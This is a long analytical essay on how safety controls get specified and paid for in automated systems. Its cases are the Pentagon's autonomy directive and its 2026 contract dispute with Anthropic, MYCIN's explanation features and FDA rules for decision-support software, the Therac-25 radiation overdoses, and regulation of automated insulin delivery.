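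The rules on testing are more specific. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get an operator's input before continuing. If its behaviour later changes, for instance through machine learning, testers must examine it again. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

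The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. American diplomats have said at United Nations talks that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that people can exercise judgement earlier, when they decide where, when and how to use a weapon. Approving each strike can also be impractical, since a ship under attack from a dozen missiles cannot wait for an officer to consider them one at a time. The directive's senior review does not apply to supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, so a new system like Patriot would probably be exempt.

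Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons. Both descriptions are fair. An evaluator can check whether a drone stayed inside its assigned area, but it is much harder to determine whether the level of human judgement was "appropriate", and the department that wants the weapon decides that.

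A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of the previous administration's limits on military AI. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners are working to short deadlines.

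### Two lines in a contract

The press's name for the memorandum refers to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of the dispute.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms allowed many uses forbidden to Anthropic's ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see the department's prompts nor enforce the terms by technical means. In July 2025 the department gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

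That autumn the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth made similar language compulsory for AI contracts and promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The objection to surveillance was partly that AI can assemble information about people on a scale that existing law did not anticipate, so a use might be lawful and still harmful.

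The Pentagon's case rested on who should make military decisions. It already had to obey the law, and it did not accept that a supplier could add further limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company for an exception, which would have involved a private firm in decisions during an operation. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold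 a critical technology creates a risk even if it means well.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise the department would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, and it gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

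### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. The 2010 law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system. The 2018 law is broader and covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function.

Judge Lin ruled on the first law on 27 August 2026 and found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government had dropped its original argument that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, because the company had no access to models once the department was running them. It still argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but the judge found nothing to support this. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security, and the day after it, Michael had written that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.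 The judge concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment. The order also stated that the department was free to choose another supplier, so the company had no right to sell on its own terms.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing what it saw as a limited financial risk to one company against interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority accepted that the company's intentions were noble. On the point about access, it answered that the department would need new versions of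 Claude and that Anthropic would decide how to train each one.

This is the strongest part of the government's case, but the reasoning would apply too broadly. Every AI company shapes its models through training, so the department could exclude any supplier whose terms it disliked. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar objection in dissent. She thought that "manipulate" meant something deceptive and that the law did not cover a contractor who openly enforced a restriction. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

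The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, but Judge Lin's ruling removed the other designation and the wider ban. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, arguing that the panel's ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

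The June memorandum, intended to settle the matter for future contracts, bars companies from disabling models that the government has already deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026).

### Who decided in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after the president's order against Anthropic. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, a targeting system that the software company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many people were working at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a target. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

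One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike.

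If a person approved each target, Maven did nothing that the directive counts as autonomous. The directive applies to weapons, and Maven is software that helps people choose targets. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole process, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Patriot crews also made the final decision to fire, but the Defense Science Board found that this protected nobody when the crews had learned to trust the machine.

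### Whose control the money buys

A military service that spends its own budget on human control mostly pays for the commander's control over the weapon, meaning that it hits what the commander intended, stops when told to and does not fall into enemy hands. The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 largely require these properties. These properties also protect civilians, since a drone that stays inside its assigned area is less likely to hit a village outside it, but they do little for people whom the commander has decided to put at risk.

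The nuclear locks gave the government control over its own commanders. Kennedy could impose them without the armed forces' support because a civilian agency built the warheads and Congress was willing to pay that agency for the locks. The Defense Department buys AI directly from companies that want its business, so an outsider has no comparable way to add controls.

The public has less control, and both sides of the Anthropic dispute claimed to speak for it. Under "all lawful uses", legislators set the limits, which is reasonable where the law is clear. But American law does not ban autonomous weapons, and the directive is a policy that the department can rewrite or waive. Anthropic's two restrictions would have protected people outside the contract, but voters had not chosen the company to protect them, and it could have dropped the restrictions at any time. Congress could write either restriction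 into law, which would bind the department and every supplier.

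## Medical advice programs: explanations for the doctor

Patriot crews had the authority to override their system but could not see why it had classified an aircraft as a missile. A doctor advised by a computer is in a similar position, and is also legally responsible for what happens to the patient. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating serious infections and could display the reasoning behind its advice. Medical research money paid for the early work, so MYCIN's explanations may be an example of a safety property that health funders paid for.

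### An adviser on antibiotics

The researchers first planned to monitor doctors' prescriptions and warn about inappropriate ones, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter of the team's own history. Such prescriptions were probably common. *Biomedical Knowledge Engineering and Infectious Diseases*, a later grant application by the pharmacologist Stanley Cohen, cites a study which concluded that one American in four had received penicillin in a single year and that nearly 90% of those prescriptions were unnecessary. But a monitoring program would have needed data from three separate Stanford computers and a specialist's knowledge of antibiotics. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, therefore worked with Cohen and the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan to first build a program that had this knowledge and questioned the doctor directly.

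The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, supported MYCIN for three years. It also paid for SUMEX-AIM, the computer MYCIN ran on, which researchers across the country shared for work on artificial intelligence in medicine. Rindfleisch's *SUMEX-AIM Resource* dates NIH support for SUMEX-AIM from 1973 to 1992.

MYCIN eventually had about 450 rules, which the team drew up with specialists in infectious disease. Under Rule 037, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), is rod-shaped, can grow with or without oxygen, and infected the patient outside a hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

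The 0.8 is a certainty factor, an expert's estimate of how strongly the conditions, if definitely true, support the conclusion. A factor of 1 means the conclusion is certain, 0 means there is no evidence either way, and a negative factor means evidence against it.

The conditions were often uncertain too. Suppose three of Rule 037's conditions are certain but the one about oxygen has a factor of only 0.8. MYCIN multiplies the lowest factor among the conditions, 0.8, by the rule's own 0.8, which gives 0.64. If a second rule supports the same family with a factor of 0.5, the program closes half of the remaining gap to certainty: 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82. These numbers are not probabilities, because a proper probability calculation would have needed extensive data on how often each finding occurs with each organism, and the team had experts' judgements instead.

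MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules whose conclusions could identify it, then tried to find out whether their conditions held by applying other rules or asking the doctor.

### Asking WHY and HOW

Every question MYCIN asked came from a rule, so the program could always show the doctor which one. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a consultation in which the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, lists the three conditions of Rule 037 that it has already established, and displays the rest of the rule. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN shows the next rule up, which uses the category to work out the organism's identity.

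HOW traces the reasoning in the other direction, from a conclusion back to the rule or answer that supports it. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites another rule, which assigned a certainty of 0.8 to that conclusion and 0.2 to the alternative. When the doctor asks how it determined that the organism is gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

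A doctor could therefore trace a recommendation back to facts that somebody typed in, and could reject any step. But the program could not explain why a rule was true. For example, one rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight, but the program had no record that the drug stains developing teeth. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* calls this missing material "support knowledge" and considers its absence most serious in teaching, where the user may not already know the rules. Its absence probably mattered on the wards too, because the team intended MYCIN for doctors who were not infection specialists.

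### A blind test on meningitis

The best evidence on MYCIN's advice comes from *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended drugs for every patient from a written summary. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved.

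The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, with individual scores from 42.5% to 62.5%. The treatment the patients had received scored 57.5%, and the student's prescriptions scored 30%. In all ten cases MYCIN's drugs would have worked against the organism that laboratories later identified. The hospital's own doctors also chose drugs that worked every time, but they used more of them than MYCIN did. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

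MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings and the best Stanford specialist received 50, so the result supports a claim that MYCIN matched the specialists, but not that it beat them. Everyone's scores were low partly because the judges disagreed with each other. In one case four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The judges saw only the prescriptions, so the test did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone.

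### What doctors asked for

The team had believed since the early 1970s that doctors would reject a program that could not explain its advice. It had no data on this and, according to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, "depended on our intuitions". In 1980 the Henry J. Kaiser Family Foundation, a health charity, paid for a survey.

Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, report the answers of 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 doctors on Stanford's faculty or affiliated with it, a response rate of 41%. The doctors rated 15 possible demands on an advice program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are seven of them:

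| Demand | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions to doctors | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| Make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| Simulate doctors' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Doctors rated explanation first of the 15 items and cared little about perfect accuracy. These ratings fit together, because somebody who expects an adviser to be wrong occasionally, as a human consultant is, needs a way to notice its mistakes.

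The survey has obvious weaknesses. All the doctors were connected with Stanford or had chosen to attend the course, and the people who wrote the questions were already convinced that explanation was essential. Above all, hardly any of the doctors had used the programs they were rating. A questionnaire about preferences cannot establish Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that doctors would reject a system that gave "dogmatic" advice even if its diagnoses were impressive.

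### Why no hospital used it

MYCIN could explain its reasoning and performed as well as specialists, yet no hospital used it routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* attributes this mostly to mundane obstacles. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on, and type answers to a long list of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When SUMEX was busy, a consultation could have taken between 30 minutes and an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics.

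Money and interest were also running out. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, some health agencies wanted finished programs to send to hospitals, private practices and military bases, and thought anyone could produce the medical rules by transcribing textbooks. Other agencies accepted that research was still necessary, but the team failed to convince them that it had to include both medical and computing work. The researchers split the proposals in two. After the three years of NIH support, only the computing half received funding, from the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and DARPA. The researchers had also become more interested in MYCIN's shortcomings as computer science than in trials on the wards. They stopped developing it in 1978, and new antibiotics made its advice out of date within five years.

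The group's next program, ONCOCIN, did reach patients. From May 1981 it helped doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic follow chemotherapy plans. It took five to seven minutes to use and replaced a handwritten form. Its success suggests that doctors cared about convenience at least as much as explanation when deciding whether to use a program, although explanation had ranked first in the survey.

### The Cures Act exemption

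Explanation acquired legal importance in December 2016, when Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and a company may need its clearance or approval before selling one. The Act exempts software that gives advice to health professionals if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out:

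1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

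The fourth criterion closely resembles a reason Cohen's application gave for MYCIN's explanations, that a doctor should be able to check the reasoning and reject the advice. It also gives companies a financial reason to provide explanations, since a program that does not show its reasoning may need FDA review while a rival that does show it does not. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers disclose information including the patients the software is for, the inputs it needs, and a plain-language account of how they developed and validated the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review advises companies that want to avoid device regulation to invest in labels and screens that support a doctor's independent judgement.

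The incentive has limits. A program that reads X-rays fails the first criterion however good its explanations are. Software that controls a treatment machine, such as an insulin pump, cannot use the exemption either, because it does more than advise a professional. The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so the company keeps its exemption even if a doctor never opens the explanation.

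The FDA revised its interpretation on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued the first revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, though the text never mentioned AI.

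The FDA still considers that software offering a single recommendation fails the third criterion, which it reads as covering advice that leaves the judgement to the professional. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples, a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, closely resembles MYCIN.

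MYCIN's advice on meningitis might still not qualify for exemption from FDA regulation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has moved its objection to "time-critical" software from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency has not defined "time-critical", but it still regulates software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. Acute meningitis can kill within a day, and doctors usually have to start treatment before the laboratory identifies the organism.

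### Did medical money produce the explanations?

NIH paid for MYCIN, but the idea of explanation came from the researchers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* says it started as a debugging tool, when Shortliffe added a command called RULE that displayed the current rule in programming code. At the project's weekly meetings, the team realised that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. A 1973 essay by Anthony Gorry, who worked on a similar program at MIT, then persuaded them that doctors would need much more. Randall Davis, a graduate student, turned RULE into WHY and added HOW. Explanation was already one of three goals in the October 1973 grant application, so the sponsor agreed to a requirement its applicants had written. This fits Kevles's account of scientists shaping their sponsors' wishes better than it fits Forman's.

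The timing does not support the funding explanation either. Research on explanation continued after NIH stopped paying for MYCIN, partly with military money. From 2017 to 2021 DARPA ran a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI), intended mainly for intelligence analysts and the operators of autonomous machines. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes its aim as AI systems whose decisions people could understand and "appropriately" trust, which is much the same property the Stanford doctors had asked for.

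Analysts, operators and doctors all have to act on a machine's advice and answer for the consequences, which probably accounts for the demand for explanations better than the source of the money does. The medical setting still influenced the design. The team first considered storing the program's knowledge as a network of linked facts. It chose rules partly because Cohen and Stanton Axline, the infection specialist who advised the project, found them easier to follow and criticise, and those rules made WHY and HOW possible.

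### Do explanations improve decisions?

DARPA's researchers had a harder task than MYCIN's, because a neural network has no rules to print. Some XAI teams built models with a more readable structure, and others trained neural networks to produce explanations along with their answers. A third approach was to experiment with an opaque model and fit a simpler one that behaved similarly. The explanation then describes the simpler model, so it can be clear and convincing but wrong about the model that made the decision. MYCIN avoided this problem because it displayed the rules it had used.

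The programme tested its methods on about 12,700 people, roughly 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* summarises the results. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting them could make it worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. Letting people correct a system increased their trust in it significantly more than explanations alone did.

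One XAI study, by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, involved radiologists and software that looked for collapsed lungs, which the programme's slides describe as a common battlefield injury. The software explained each decision by showing similar images. The radiologists could predict the software's answer better than they could identify the condition. That is useful for learning when to distrust the software, but it does not show that patients would receive better diagnoses.

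*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making* compared decisions people made alone, with an AI's prediction, and with both a prediction and an explanation. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations added no specific benefit. The participants were not choosing treatments, so the result may not carry over to doctors, who have more knowledge to check an explanation against.

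These findings give some support to the fourth Cures Act criterion, because the main reason to let doctors review recommendations is to catch the wrong ones. They also support the FDA's caution about urgent decisions, when a doctor has little time to interpret anything. Teach and Shortliffe found in 1980 that people prefer to have explanations, and DARPA's studies found the same, but this preference is poor evidence that explanations improve their decisions. A company can satisfy the law and please its customers with an explanation that never helps a doctor notice a mistake.

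## Treatment machines: Therac-25 and automated insulin delivery

A doctor could ignore MYCIN's advice, but nobody can take back a dose that a machine has given. Machines that treat patients directly fall outside the Cures Act exemption for advice software, and their safety depends mostly on what the maker builds in. The maker of the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, chose its safeguards almost alone, and six patients received massive overdoses. Automated insulin delivery can also kill with a wrong dose, but patients, a charity and a regulator helped decide how it should work.

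### A radiation machine with fewer locks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company that mainly designed nuclear reactors, built the Therac-25. In the early 1970s it had worked with a French company, CGR, to add a small computer to two of CGR's existing radiation machines. The resulting Therac-6 and Therac-20 could run without the computer and kept their hardware interlocks, the circuits and mechanical devices that stop the beam from firing when something is out of place.

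AECL designed the Therac-25 alone. It was smaller and cheaper to produce than earlier machines, and hospitals needed only one for two kinds of treatment. AECL also replaced some of the older hardware interlocks with software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) suggests that companies did this because they thought hardware backups were not worth the expense, or because they trusted software more than hardware. Leveson and Turner could not see AECL's internal records, so they could not say which reason applied here.

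One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, starting from Therac-6 code. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it gave, without justification, a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy. SIFT's engineers, who had to meet a similarly small failure probability, had concluded that they would need to prove their program correct.

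No outside sponsor appears to have set requirements for the Therac-25's software. Hospitals paid for finished machines, and the FDA required only a notification that the Therac-25 was substantially equivalent to a product already on sale.

### Eight seconds

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, and a cone-shaped filter then absorbed much of the output. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the target and filter into the beam's path for X-ray treatment, and moved in magnets to spread the beam for electron treatment. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the beam hit the patient at nearly full strength.

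In Tyler, Texas, this happened twice, in the following way:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, when the prescription was for electrons, and moved to the bottom of the screen. The program recorded the entry as complete.
2. One part of the program chose the X-ray beam settings and began to set several magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, typed "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over.
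4. Another part of the program, running at the same time, read the corrected entry and turned the turntable to the electron position.
5. The first part should have kept checking for corrections while it set the magnets. Because of a programming error it checked only at the beginning, so it kept the X-ray settings.
6. The screen showed an electron treatment and "beam ready", and the operator started the beam.

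The error occurred only when the operator typed quickly. Engineers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which of two simultaneous processes finishes first.

The beam also overwhelmed the detectors that measured the dose. In the first Tyler accident, the screen showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested, along with the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected such messages to appear only during its own development work. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed, as usual. The patient was getting up to look for help when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

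### Six accidents and the maker's denials

AECL installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. A normal single treatment was about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses below are estimates, because hospitals that simulated the faults measured very different amounts.

| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | The patient lost a breast and the use of an arm |
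| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; the patient died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower | Skin grafts and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis, then death after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Death after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Death in April from complications; the patient also had terminal cancer |

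After the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later the company's engineers said it could not. After the Hamilton accident, AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch on the turntable. It redesigned that part and told hospitals that safety had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude".

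Yakima's physicist later gave that figure as a reason the staff had not suspected the machine when their first patient developed burns. In February 1986 AECL wrote to Yakima that an overdose was impossible and that no other patient had suffered similar damage. AECL already knew about the Hamilton accident by then, and the Marietta patient had sued the company three months earlier.

In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to confirm the turntable's position. In November the Canadian regulator also asked AECL to add one, and to make the machine shut down completely after a dose fault instead of pausing. AECL did not install the device, but it reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three.

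Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL then sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the hazard, and on 2 May 1986 the agency declared the machine defective. Hospitals kept using the machine while AECL revised its repair plan.

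The second Yakima accident exposed a different error. While the operator prepared a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a counter, and it skipped the turntable check whenever the counter was zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed "set" at that moment, and the beam fired while a mirror for lining up the patient was still in its path.

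In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25. An FDA official wrote that it was "impossible" for the agency to find every way the software could fail. The final repair plan, in July, therefore relied heavily on hardware. One new circuit cut the beam after a single excessive pulse. The old shutdown had taken about 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver a massive dose. Another device tracked the turntable independently.

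Hospital physicists had pushed for much of this. A Vancouver clinic had already added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. In March 1987, AECL, its customers and the regulators met for a day, reviewed all six accidents and agreed on a list of changes. AECL adopted three of the hardware changes users had requested and left out two.

### What regulators ask of device software

During the recall, the FDA asked AECL for documents the agency had not required before the sale, including written software requirements, a test plan and evidence that repairs had not broken anything else. AECL replied that it had no single test plan because it had tested hardware and software together over many years. At the time, only manufacturers and importers had to report injuries, and a congressional study found that the FDA heard of less than 1% of the deaths, injuries and malfunctions in hospitals.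 A 1990 law required hospitals to report as well.

Since 1997, American rules have required device makers to document their designs and validate their software. Under guidance from 2023, the FDA asks them to submit a risk analysis, the software's requirements, test results and a list of known unfixed errors, with more detail if a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. Makers of devices that connect to a network must also explain how they will handle security flaws.

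The first artificial pancreas systems faced heavier demands. According to *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, the FDA put them in class III, its highest risk category, where a company must get approval rather than just notify the agency. *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system* summarises the FDA's 2012 guidance, in which the agency asks for a description of the sensor, the dosing algorithm, the pump and the links between them, and expects most makers to keep studying patients after approval.

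### A charity pays for an artificial pancreas

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, while too much can make a person unconscious within hours, and some people die in their sleep.

In 2005 Jeffrey Brewer, an internet entrepreneur whose son had type 1 diabetes, offered the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation (JDRF) $1 million on the condition that it pay for research into connecting glucose sensors to insulin pumps. Parents had founded the charity to find a cure, and part of the board fought the gift. One member also argued that Johnson & Johnson spent hundreds of millions on diabetes research and that a million would change nothing. This account probably favours the charity, because it comes from a history that Douglas Lowenstein,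 whose daughter has the disease, wrote for JDRF (called Breakthrough T1D since 2024). The project still has critics, including JDCA (2025), which tracks research towards a cure and calls the project the "definitive shift away from cure" as the charity's priority.

Breakthrough T1D's *What is the pipeline?* puts its spending on automated insulin delivery at $171 million between 2005 and 2024. Device makers had been reluctant to let a computer control a system that could kill a patient if it malfunctioned, according to Fox News' *the risky bet behind the first artificial pancreas for diabetes patients*. Medtronic, which dominated the pump market, also had little commercial reason to hurry.

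At an early meeting, FDA officials told JDRF's staff to think about testing in mice before people. With JDRF money, Boris Kovatchev at the University of Virginia and Claudio Cobelli at Padua instead built a simulator, which used equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body and had 300 virtual patients of different ages. In January 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of dosing algorithms, and the first hospital trial in Virginia began three months later. The charity's chief scientist thinks the simulator saved at least five years.

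The simulator ran one patient through a day in under two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*. At that speed, simulating a year for all 300 patients would take about two and a half days. Researchers can also use simulation to test faults that would be unethical to inflict on people, and *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists sensor dropouts, large calibration errors and meals that the patient forgets to announce. Good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in real patients. A simulator that tests the algorithm and not the finished pump would probably miss a race condition like the one at Tyler.

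### One night on the control loop

*Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* (Kovatchev, 2018) describes the main parts of the loop. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose about every five minutes. It measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which in most studies lags behind blood glucose by 4 to 10 minutes. An algorithm then calculates a dose. Some algorithms react to the glucose level and how it is changing. Others, now more common in research, use a model of the patient to forecast glucose and base the dose on that forecast, which helps because insulin under the skin acts slowly. Both types need to account for insulin on board, the insulin from earlier doses that is still working.

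Suppose an adult's pump normally delivers 0.8 units of insulin an hour, and each extra unit lowers glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl). The controller aims for 120 mg/dl, within a usual target range of 70 to 180. It can have at most 1 unit of its own corrections active at once. These numbers are invented, and commercial systems have their own rules.

- **11 p.m., dose calculation.** The sensor reads 220, which is 100 above target and would seem to need 2 units. But 1.5 units from dinner are still active and should lower glucose by 75, to 145. The controller therefore adds only 0.5 units. If it ignored the dinner insulin and gave 2 units, glucose would fall by 175, to a dangerous 45.
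- **2 a.m., suspension.** Three readings in a row are 110, 104 and 98. At that rate glucose will reach 62 in half an hour, so the pump stops. Insulin already under the skin keeps working, and glucose drifts down to 80 before it levels off. The pump restarts after 45 minutes. It has withheld 0.6 units, which would have taken glucose down another 30, to 50.
- **4 a.m., return to manual mode.** The sensor stops transmitting. The controller can't calculate a dose without readings, so after a set time it sounds an alarm and goes back to 0.8 units an hour, the rate the patient and doctor had chosen.

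The 1-unit limit matters most when the sensor reads too high. If glucose is really 120 but the sensor reads 300, the controller will calculate a correction of 3.6 units, enough to lower glucose by 180, which is more than the patient has. With the limit, glucose falls to about 70. The same limit slows treatment when a reading of 300 is correct, so the designer has to weigh the risk of giving too much insulin against the risk of giving too little.

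### Patients ask for less delay

In 2009 Aaron Kowalski, a JDRF scientist with diabetes, published a six-step plan. The first step was a pump that stopped when glucose was low, which would worry regulators less because a false reading could not make it give extra insulin. The last was a fully automatic system that used several hormones.

The FDA's draft guidance of June 2011 covered only the first step, which patients in more than 40 other countries could already buy. JDRF, which had sent the agency its own draft in March, then collected more than 120,000 signatures and ran full-page newspaper advertisements. The FDA moved the work to a different team, whose leader, Stayce Beck, recalls using the charity's draft "to heavily resource our version". The final guidance, issued in November 2012, set out how companies could test their systems outside hospitals.

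The patients therefore pressed mainly for the FDA to allow trials sooner, not for extra safeguards. They had good reason, since they were already in danger every night. JDRF's own sensor trial had shown that people who met a recommended glucose target still spent about 80 minutes a day with dangerously low glucose.

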